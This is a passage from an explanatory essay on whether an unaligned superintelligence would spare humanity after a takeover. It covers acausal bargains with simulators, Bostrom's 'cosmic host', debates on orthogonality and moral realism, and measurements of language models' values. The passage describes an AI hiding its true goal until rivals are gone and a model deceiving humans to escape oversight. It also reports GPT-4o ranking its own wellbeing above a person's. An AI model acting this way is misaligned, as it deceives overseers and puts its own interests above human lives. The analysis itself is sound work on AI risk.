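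Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain the two main answers. Under causal decision theory, you should choose the best act while holding fixed whatever you can't control. The money is already in the boxes, so you should take both. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that goes with the best prospects. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box is worth a × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box is therefore better whenever a is above 50.05%.

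In acausal trade, each side makes a choice and predicts the other's. Humans in a world where alignment succeeded would give up ten planets to save another Earth, and a machine in a world where alignment failed would give up one planet to get ten. The two sides can never communicate, but the humans can work out what the machine would do, and the machine can work out whether the humans would give up the ten planets. If both predictions are good enough, each side gets something it prefers.

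A machine that followed causal decision theory might refuse the bargain, because nothing it did in its own world could cause a payment in another. Simulations partly solve this problem. If the machine might be inside one, its choice might cause the payment directly. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason this way, as he believes many people do.

### How rare is success?

Soares had already argued against bargains of this kind, and he and Matolcsi debated the proposal at length. Soares's main objection concerns q, the share of worlds in which humans succeed. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events at the smallest scale split reality into branches. If you think we have a 20% chance of solving alignment, it doesn't follow that we solve it in 20% of the branches that start from today. Your 20% may reflect uncertainty about whether our civilisation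 is able to solve it, and if it isn't, we may fail in almost all of those branches.

Soares supposed that we were 75 even-odds coincidences away from success. The successful branches would then have a share of

(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

and he calculated that their inhabitants would struggle to buy the losers a single star, even with all the matter they had.

How serious this is depends on what the machine gives up. Matolcsi, like Greenblatt, accepts that the machine may lose more from delay than from giving up the planet. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of everything reachable. The table shows the least that survivors would have to give a machine that values resources in proportion to their amount.

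| Share of worlds where humans succeed | Price if sparing Earth costs one planet | Price if it costs a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | One part in 5 billion of what the survivors own |
| 1% | 99 planets | One part in 50 million |
| One in a million | 1 million planets | One part in 5,000 |
| One in 10 billion | 10 billion planets | Twice what they own |
| 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.8 × 10²² planets | 7.6 trillion times what they own |

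If competing alien civilisations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the machine could lose as much as one part in 100 million by delaying a year. He expects that people would happily set aside one part in 10 million to make up for this. The machine would again be offered ten times what it gives up, so the required probability is again 1/11.

He also questions why we should count only the branches that start from today. The AI only has to believe that some civilisation much like ours succeeded and kept a promise like this one, and that civilisation could have split from ours 200 years ago. Soares accepted that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, because they could change which people were born. But he thought survivors from such a distant branch would have a huge number of doomed populations to worry about and little reason to choose ours.

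Another commenter argued against the figure of 75 using Soares's own career. Whether someone like him is born can depend on a single quantum event, so if his work lowers the risk of disaster by even one part in 10 billion, a few coincidences must be able to change our chances by far more than 10⁻²³. This is a good argument that success isn't quite that rare. But as the table shows, even one in 10 billion would be too rare for the bargain to work if sparing us delayed the machine by a year.

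### Would the survivors know what to offer?

Soares also pointed out that not every unaligned AI would want paperclips. Some might want giant gold obelisks, and survivors might not be able to work out what the AI in our world wanted. Matolcsi replied that simulators don't need to know what our AI wants, because they can observe what their simulated AI wants. If they simulate a fair sample of the AIs that humans might build, each kind of AI will appear in simulations about as often as it takes over real worlds, and can expect its share of the rewards.

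Soares at first doubted that anyone could produce a realistic enough sample. While the two were negotiating a bet about this, Matolcsi persuaded him that he was wrong. Survivors could, for example, watch for an alien species about to launch an unaligned AI and use that as their sample.

But some AIs might want things that no decent person would give them. Matolcsi's mildest example is an AI that loves fox-hunting. He would offer it thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. If an AI wanted to torture people and would accept no substitute, a deal might be impossible.

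The AI might also have to consider that other simulators could reward it for something else. One commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer larger rewards, because some people would give up far more than one planet to save an Earth, whereas a machine that values all planets equally would lose by making that trade.

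### Would they pay?

The survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. If so, splitting resources between worlds would be wasteful.

For a total utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the bargain is bad on any terms the machine would accept. A machine that values planets by their number will agree only if it gains more of them, averaged over all worlds, than it gives up. A total utilitarian also values planets roughly in proportion to their number, since each could support billions of happy lives, and so loses from the trade. If the machine received ten planets for sparing one, success and failure were equally likely, and people ran one simulation per success, people would give up ten planets full of flourishing lives to save one ordinary Earth.

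The trade therefore depends on people who care much more about saving an Earth than about filling the tenth extra planet. Matolcsi is one of them, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He argues that not everyone has to agree, since a small minority could provide all the resources the trade requires. If Soares really expects survivors to refuse, Matolcsi adds, he should tell the parents he warns about AI that a tiny amount of resources could make their children safer, but that people would rather use it for something more fun.

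Matolcsi promised to keep humanity's side of the bargain if he reaches such a future, and hopes an AI will treat his promise as evidence that others would too. But he worries that he will feel differently once he and his friends are safe. One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all their money on comic books and action figures when they grow up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. That's plausible for one sentimental adult, but the AI has to predict what an entire civilisation would do.

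The simulations would also contain people, or things that behave like people. If these simulated people were conscious, the survivors would be creating whole populations and letting a hostile AI take over their world. Matolcsi would prefer to use unconscious imitations or willing actors. If that let the AI tell it was in a simulation, he thinks the survivors should give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

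Soares eventually accepted that someone might pay, but he thought the simulations were unnecessary because an AI could store scans of our brains and sell them to aliens it met later. Some buyers might be kind, and others might want us for their own purposes. His best guess about our fate after a takeover remained "oblivion". Matolcsi still favours simulations, partly because they could influence an AI that had concluded there were no friendly aliens within reach.

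### The cosmic host

An AI may have to consider more than one group of simulators. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be ancient alien civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. The universe may be infinite, in which case it almost certainly contains civilisations far more advanced than ours, and if we live in a simulation, somebody is running it.

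Like Matolcsi's survivors, members of the host could influence places they can't reach. They could predict how others will behave and reward them for it elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that members may also have developed common norms, which a newcomer would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect. He compares the newcomer to a passenger in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The passenger may be strong enough to close it, but should probably leave it alone.

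If one of these norms forbade killing the species that created you, an indifferent machine might spare us out of prudence. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity, gives a reason such a norm might exist. A machine that spreads across space will need to build other machines, and signals limited to the speed of light will be too slow for it to supervise them closely. Those machines may one day be able to destroy it, so it has an interest in a general rule that creations don't destroy their creators. A machine that could make perfectly loyal successors would have little need for the rule.

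Nobody knows what the host's norms are, if it has any, and Bostrom doesn't claim that they favour humans. He mainly argues that we should be humble and build a superintelligence that will be a good cosmic citizen. The host might even want us to build it soon, since a long delay could mean that we never do.

The host might also not care whether that superintelligence was aligned with us. Bostrom observes that human desires are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that shared our values might therefore be easier for the host to accommodate than one that always wanted more resources, and the host would then have a reason to hope that we solve alignment. But if failed alignment usually produces AIs that share a goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might prefer us to fail.

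*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from 2026, lists five assumptions behind the idea. Advanced minds must be rational in roughly the sense we understand, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five have about a 33% chance. Advanced civilisations might also prefer to hide from each other, or have no interest in what happens elsewhere.

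The critique also distinguishes acausal trade from cooperation based on similarity, in which you cooperate because someone who thinks as you do will probably make the same choice. Similarity could give a superintelligence a reason to be considerate towards other superintelligences, but it protects humans much less, because our decisions may have very little in common with the machine's. The host could protect us only if some of its members wanted us alive and were willing to reward the machine for sparing us.

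## Whether a more intelligent mind would discover morality

A machine that spares us for a reward needn't care whether we live. Many people hope instead that a superintelligence would understand ethics better than any human philosopher, realise that killing us was wrong, and leave us alone even if nobody rewarded it.

The hope that a superintelligent machine would discover morality and therefore spare human beings depends on three claims: that there are moral truths a better reasoner would find, that finding them would move the machine to act on them, and that what they require would protect human beings. Someone could be right about any one of these claims and wrong about the others.

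### Why intelligence might not change a goal

Some hope that a more intelligent mind would discover morality. The main argument against this is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, which is the argument Bostrom gives for the orthogonality thesis.

Decision theory keeps planning and goals apart in the same way. In the standard model, an agent picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

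EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is how much the agent wants that outcome. Everything the agent learns about the world goes into P. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could melt down a hospital and make a million paperclips. It might learn that the patients were terrified, and use this to predict which of them would fight back. But their terror has a utility of zero, so melting down the hospital is still worth a million paperclips, minus any lost because patients fight back.

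The philosopher David Hume gave the classic defence of this separation in the eighteenth century. He thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. If you believe a charity saves lives, you will give to it only if you also want to save lives, or do the right thing, or impress your friends. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without acquiring any new final goals.

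Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have moral beliefs that motivated it, but also a desire for paperclips that always outweighed them. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, and still steer the world towards some result.

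He makes a similar point about moral realism. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully.

The thesis is hard to refute, partly because it is only about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* partly closes the gap between the two claims. It starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and does whatever promises the most reward. AIXI could never run on a real computer, but it works with any reward. The paper then argues that physically possible agents could also have almost any goal, that people able to build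 a human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence we could build, directly or through earlier machines.

If that's right, a careless builder can't count on the machine's intelligence to correct the mistake. But we can't infer from this claim which goals AI companies are likely to produce, which is partly a question for experiments on real models.

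### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for AI risk depends on an ambiguity. In their reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon say that people use "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict that we will lose control mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them. People who say that intelligence can go with any goal mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a goal that someone has already set. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

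Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make a machine dangerous. They point out that a chess program can be superhuman without representing anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could see things as the general does could also ask whether winning was worth it.

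Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that beat the best human Go players. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not to realise that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that being able to consider a thought differs from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought we can, but it is less likely than we are to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. A machine that cares only about winning at Go can likewise consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility"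 means winning fewer games of Go, the thought is false, and the machine rejects it because it is intelligent. If it means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and still go ahead with the killing.

Any Go-playing machine can use the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off, but it can use the fact that some things matter more than Go only if it already cares about those things. So the distinction between these two kinds of fact doesn't seem arbitrary. A historian can know more church law than most priests without believing in God, and a superintelligence could likewise know more about morality than every moral philosopher without caring about being moral.

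Müller and Cannon include "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" among the thoughts that the machine supposedly can't reach, but this one is an exception. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. It will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. Even a machine that cared only about Go would have a reason to avoid this.

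#### Would it ever revise its goal?

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but he doubts that it would often change the goal. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and a paperclip maximiser's standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make 10³⁰ paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching to ecosystem preservation, it will keep its goal. Bostrom calls this reason for protecting one's goals "goal-content integrity".

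A machine may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that orders the paperclip maximiser to start preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would promptly rewrite its goal. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others inspect its code, so that they would trust it. This is close to what Matolcsi's bargain asks of a machine. Häggström's and Bostrom's machines would change their goals without discovering anything about morality.

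The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips. He admits that this reasoning is a little circular. It assumes that stable final goals are possible, which someone who believes in the power of moral truth might deny.

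Müller and Cannon think an instrumentally intelligent AI could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Are there moral truths to find?

Häggström's reply would fail if "wrong" had an objective meaning that a machine couldn't ignore. This would require three conditions, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". An objectively true morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to obey it.

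Many philosophers accept the first part. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% towards anti-realism. Realists often compare ethics with mathematics. We can't see numbers, but we would expect any advanced civilisation to agree that seven is prime.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker when it comes to how truths are found. Mathematicians who start from the same axioms can check each other's proofs. Philosophers test moral theories against their judgements about particular cases, such as whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, and they disagree about which judgements to trust. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that evolution heavily influenced these judgements. For example, ancestors who thought parents should look after their children left more descendants,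 and would have done so whether or not the belief was true. A machine without this history might be free of our biases, but it might also have no moral judgements to test theories against.

Reasoning alone may not be enough to discover morality. Someone who had never felt pain could learn everything about nerves and still miss what is bad about pain. If some moral truths can only be fully understood through feeling, a machine without feelings might never fully grasp them, however intelligent it became. The capacity to feel would then be an example of the missing faculty that Bostrom has in mind.

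A machine that learned from human writing would at least begin with our moral judgements. It could then improve on them, or treat them only as facts about what humans say.

### Could reason alone condemn a goal?

Chalmers took up the question in 2010. He contrasted Hume with Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, machines that grew more intelligent would grow more moral too. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He also saw a drawback to Kant's view, which is that later machines might throw out the values we had given to earlier ones. (This would be good news for anyone who lived at the mercy of a machine's owners.)

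Christine Korsgaard developed one of the best-known modern versions of Kant's argument. Very roughly, when I pursue something, I treat it as worth pursuing because I, a rational agent, have chosen it. I must therefore value rational agency, and I have no good reason to value it only in myself. Allan Gibbard replied that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering in the world as possible could be perfectly coherent.

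The paperclip maximiser seems an even harder case for Korsgaard. It values paperclips, but not because it chose them, and it puts no value on its own choices. It would let someone melt it down once nothing else remained to turn into paperclips. The philosopher R. M. Hare used the word "fanatic" for people who would apply a terrible principle even to themselves. You can't accuse such people of making an exception in their own favour.

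#### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some goals were irrational even if a person held them consistently. He imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. If this preference is irrational, wanting to turn conscious beings into paperclips might be irrational too.

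Bostrom answers that the man could still be brilliant at planning, even if we call him irrational. This matters for predicting what a machine will do, because a talent for planning is what would make it dangerous.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) recounts Street's example of what such a person's life would be like. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that she is bad at planning after all, because she keeps changing her goals and then fighting the results.

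This is a good criticism of Hortense, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which wants the same thing every day. To condemn the maximiser's goal, we would need Parfit's stronger claim that some things aren't worth wanting even if you want them consistently. The machine would also have to care about reasons of that kind.

#### Knowing and caring

Philosophers disagree about how moral judgement is related to motivation. *Internalists* think that sincerely judging an act to be wrong always gives you some motivation not to do it. *Externalists* think you can make the judgement and not care. In the 2009 survey, 35% favoured internalism, 30% favoured externalism, and the rest gave another answer.

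Many internalists would accept that other desires can outweigh the motivation that comes with a moral judgment. Plenty of people think eating meat is wrong but eat it anyway. A machine could similarly judge that killing us was wrong, feel some reluctance, and still do it.

Even slight reluctance might be enough, though, if Greenblatt is right that sparing us would take less than a billionth of a machine's resources. Moral knowledge could then supply the slight care that Christiano hoped would come from training. As before, we would be safer if the machine reserved a share of its resources for doing the right thing than if it put a modest fixed value on each life.

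In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose building moral motivation into machines. They trace human morality to the care that mammals have for their young. They want to give machines a sense of self and empathy for others, so that they can tell good from evil and will choose to put people's wellbeing first. But they would also keep humans in charge of the final decisions. They note that a machine that understands other minds well could use that understanding to deceive us and escape oversight. On this view, understanding people makes a machine more capable of both kindness and cruelty, but isn't enough to make it kind.

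### A goal the machine has to learn

Petersen begins what he calls the best story he can tell for the hope by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is a very vague instruction. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones that would snap if anyone used them. It is also unclear whether a paperclip still counts if there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

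But on Hume's view, it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the machine corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along. Without a deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can learn by seeking coherence, which means looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks people do this too. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, we think he has found a better goal, without having to suppose that he secretly had it from the start.

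Petersen then asks whose goals the machine would try to fit together. A superintelligence that can copy and rewrite itself won't see a sharp line between its future self and a successor, so it will want its successors to carry on with its goals. It will also see that it is its designers' successor in the same way. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it will make a sensible number of useful ones. Since the designers' goals were bound up with other people's, the machine will end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

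Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. The machine wants its successors to share its goals because that will get it more of what it wants now. Serving its designers' goals won't do that unless it already wants to serve them. We understand why evolution gave us a taste for sugar, but we don't feel obliged to use that taste as evolution "intended". Still, Petersen has found a gap in the picture of a machine with a fixed goal. If the goal is vague, the machine has to decide somehow what the goal means before it can protect it. A machine built to decide this by its designers' intentions might behave much as he describes.

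Petersen also admits that none of this applies to a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips whose alloy, shape and size are specified so exactly that the machine has nothing left to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thinks this matters for how much we spend on AI safety, because the money could instead save people from starvation today. But he wouldn't rely on a 30% chance, and he thinks we should be very careful.

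### Land's pill

Nick Land, a British philosopher who is a hero to many accelerationists, rejects the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes his argument at length. Most writers on AI risk see the drives for survival, resources and greater capability as means to an agent's final goal. Land thinks these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, every final goal in nature began as a means and grew until creatures wanted it for its own sake. Curiosity would be an example. It helped animals find food, and now people study distant galaxies they will never visit.

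Land considers intelligence itself the greatest of these drives. He thinks a machine clever enough to improve itself would drop any petty goal its makers had given it and pursue more intelligence instead.

Land defends this with a variation on an older thought experiment, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because refusing would mean trusting something more than intelligence, and Gandhi would have to rely on his intelligence to argue for that.

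However, Gandhi could instead look for a slower way to become more intelligent, and stop if he noticed himself becoming cruel. You can also rely on intelligence to achieve your goals without relying on it to choose them.

Land's history of values also doesn't prove enough to support his conclusion. Parents love their children for their own sake, even if that love evolved because it helped spread genes. And evolution had no engineer who could write a goal directly into a creature.

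#### Would a fixed goal be a handicap?

Land's admirers argue, more practically, that machines with fixed goals would lose to machines that pursued only intelligence. Unlike its rivals, a paperclip maximiser would have to check what counted as a paperclip each time it revised its understanding of physics.

The extra work might not put the maximiser at much of a disadvantage. If it slowed the maximiser's growth by 1%, the maximiser would have grown about 810-millionfold by the time a rival had grown a billionfold. The maximiser could also behave exactly as its rivals did until the competition was over, and only then start making paperclips. By that point, nobody would be left to punish it for having a silly goal. So competition would wipe out fixed goals only if it was fierce and went on for a very long time.

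Learning could still change a machine's values without replacing them all with a love of intelligence. jessicata (2024), who reviewed Land's collected posts in *Book review*, thinks Land is overconfident but also rejects the idea that values and intelligence are wholly independent. Häggström relays an analogy from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which every possible goal is a point on a landscape and a machine's goal is a ball that may roll as the machine reflects. The ball can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always rolls to the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a few dozen valleys, some of them good for us. People working on alignment would then have to find out which valleys were good and start the machine's goal in one of them.

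The machine Land envisions, which wants only more intelligence, would be terrible for us because it would have every reason to turn the Earth into computers. Land knows this, and dismisses human concerns as "monkey business". In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects that something isn't justified just because it is destined to win. Even if a virus were certain to kill everyone, that wouldn't make the deaths justified.

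### Would moral truths protect us?

If there are moral truths, and a superintelligence finds and obeys them, what happens to us depends on what those truths are. The table shows what would follow if the machine became convinced of various moral views and could painlessly replace us with happier minds.

| Moral view | Would replacing us be right? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes, and sparing us would be wrong | There would be more wellbeing in total |
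| Only the reduction of suffering matters | It would be better to remove us and create nobody | Nobody would be left to suffer |
| An act is wrong only if it is worse for someone | No | We would lose our lives, and minds that never exist lose nothing |
| People have a right not to be killed | No | Benefits to others don't cancel the right |
| Contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon understands it | No | The victims could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it |
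| Morality is a bargain for mutual advantage | It wouldn't be wrong | A machine with nothing to gain from us owes us nothing |

The utilitarian case for replacing us could be strong. The bodies of 8 billion humans use roughly 800 gigawatts. If a machine could run an equally happy mind on one watt, the same power would support 800 billion such minds. A total utilitarian would count that as a hundred times as much happiness, and more if the new minds were happier than we are. Häggström describes a similar passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about turning matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. We would all die in the conversion, because human brains are far from the best arrangement.

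Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and we keep the Milky Way. This would give up only about one galaxy in a hundred billion. A strict total utilitarian would still refuse, because one galaxy could hold an enormous number of happy minds. We could choose this compromise only if moral truth didn't compel the machine by itself, so that its makers could choose what it valued.

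Müller and Cannon raise a similar possibility. They say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse this view, and that a superintelligence might come to agree. They add that it would then be odd to call extinction a "risk", though most people about to die would probably still call it one.

A machine that believed in rights might not leave us as we are either. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. If animals also have a right to life, a morally excellent machine might spare us but stop us from killing them. We might then lose control over much of what we now decide for ourselves.

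#### A machine that wasn't sure

A wise machine might also be unsure which moral view was correct. Suppose it is 90% confident in total utilitarianism and 10% confident that killing us would violate our rights. Replacing 8 billion people with 800 billion minds would create 792 billion extra lives. If the machine multiplies each view's stakes by its probability, it will spare us only if it counts each killing as worse than the loss of

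(0.9 × 792) ÷ (0.1 × 8) = 891

happy lives. It might instead treat the two views like parties in a parliament and let each control a share of its resources. The believers in rights would then have a tenth of everything, which is vastly more than we need. So even if we knew exactly how confident the machine was in each moral view, we couldn't tell whether it would spare us without also knowing how it handled doubt.

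### If there are no moral truths

Anti-realists think that no moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence has no such truths to discover. It could understand the best argument against murder and still commit murder without making a mistake.

People who reject moral truth can still give reasons for objecting to human extinction. Müller and Cannon suggest that such a person can say only that extinction is bad by their own ethics and may be good by someone else's, with no way to discuss which is better. Häggström, who is very sceptical about moral realism but argues about ethics almost every day, calls this a straw man. People can show each other that a view has consequences they hate, rests on a factual mistake, or conflicts with something else they believe. This works because humans care about many of the same things, so it might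 not work on a machine.

Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing moral facts. Blackburn says he is just as certain as any moral realist that you mustn't stomp on babies. In his view, realists who add that this is *true* are often only adding emphasis.

Anti-realism also implies that nothing in the universe requires us to make way for machines, just as nothing requires humans to survive. A mother can pull her child out of a fire without first proving that the universe values the child's life. Pollack makes this point against Land, and says he sides with humans whether or not nature has higher purposes. If it has none, he argues, he is free to choose goals such as loving his neighbour and helping human societies to be healthy and happy, and nobody can tell him that he should have chosen intelligence.

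Anti-realists can want machines to replace us, or want humanity to survive, without needing objective moral facts to support their preference. Each side would have to persuade other people by appealing to what those people already care about, and most people care a great deal about staying alive.

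## What present AI models have been measured to value

Researchers have begun to measure what existing AI models seem to value. Nearly all of this work concerns language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before companies train them further to be helpful and harmless.

### Choosing between a kayak and a horse

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models with 500 short descriptions of events. Some were trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some were political, and in one an asteroid devastated the Earth. The researchers showed a model two events at a time and asked it to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. They repeated each pair ten times in each order. One choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from permanent deletion.

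They then looked for a utility function that could explain the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both standard deviations are 1 and the mean for x is 0.69 higher, the model should choose x about 69% of the time.

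Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted numbers could predict answers they had kept aside. Their method predicted 92.0% of these correctly for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models generally had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options formed a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak.

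The team could also work out the utilities from the internal activity of the larger models, but not the smallest. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

The answers clearly aren't random, but this doesn't prove that a model has a single set of values of its own. The researchers also had a model answer as various American politicians. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce several coherent sets of preferences depending on the role it is playing, and the helpful assistant that most people talk to may be another such role.

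### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare the value of different lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome. For each group, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the number of people, a is how strongly the model responds to numbers, and b is how much it values saving one person from that group. They could then work out how many people from one group were worth as much as one person from another.

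In a test covering 11 countries, GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Another experiment compared years of healthy life for particular people and AI systems. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the only person it ranked above itself was the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai. It ranked "other AI agent" much lower, below most of the people on the list but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. These rankings seem to show a preference for itself more than for AI systems in general.

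Even a fairly mild preference for Japanese lives could produce an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries and b is higher for Japan by d, one Japanese life is worth e^(d/a) American lives. The table uses invented numbers. In every row, d is 0.69 and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 69% of the time.

| Response to numbers (a) | American lives worth one Japanese life |
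|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 10 |

A model with the values in the last row would choose one Japanese life over nine American ones about 51% of the time. It would still be appalling for a hospital to choose patients this way, but much of the problem would be that the number of lives barely affected the model's choices. People share this failing. In one well-known survey, respondents offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

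These results also count against the idea that GPT-4o is indifferent to human lives. An indifferent machine wouldn't have an exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, because it wouldn't care how many of either it saved.

### How much depends on the question

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to pick A in such cases, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. When the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, it picked the same option in either order. The researchers therefore counted "always A" as indifference, and their predictions improved.

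Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared again.

The two results are compatible. A prejudiced person may still tick "no preference" on a form, and Mazeika's team had already noted that a model may deny ranking countries when asked directly. Companies also train models to give fair-sounding answers. But a firm preference for Japanese lives could have shown up even when GPT-4o was allowed to answer "no preference", and it never did, so the forced choices may mostly have revealed how the model breaks ties.

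Small changes to a question can also change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in two countries. In a separate test with job applications, asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating an application also changed some of its apparent preferences considerably.

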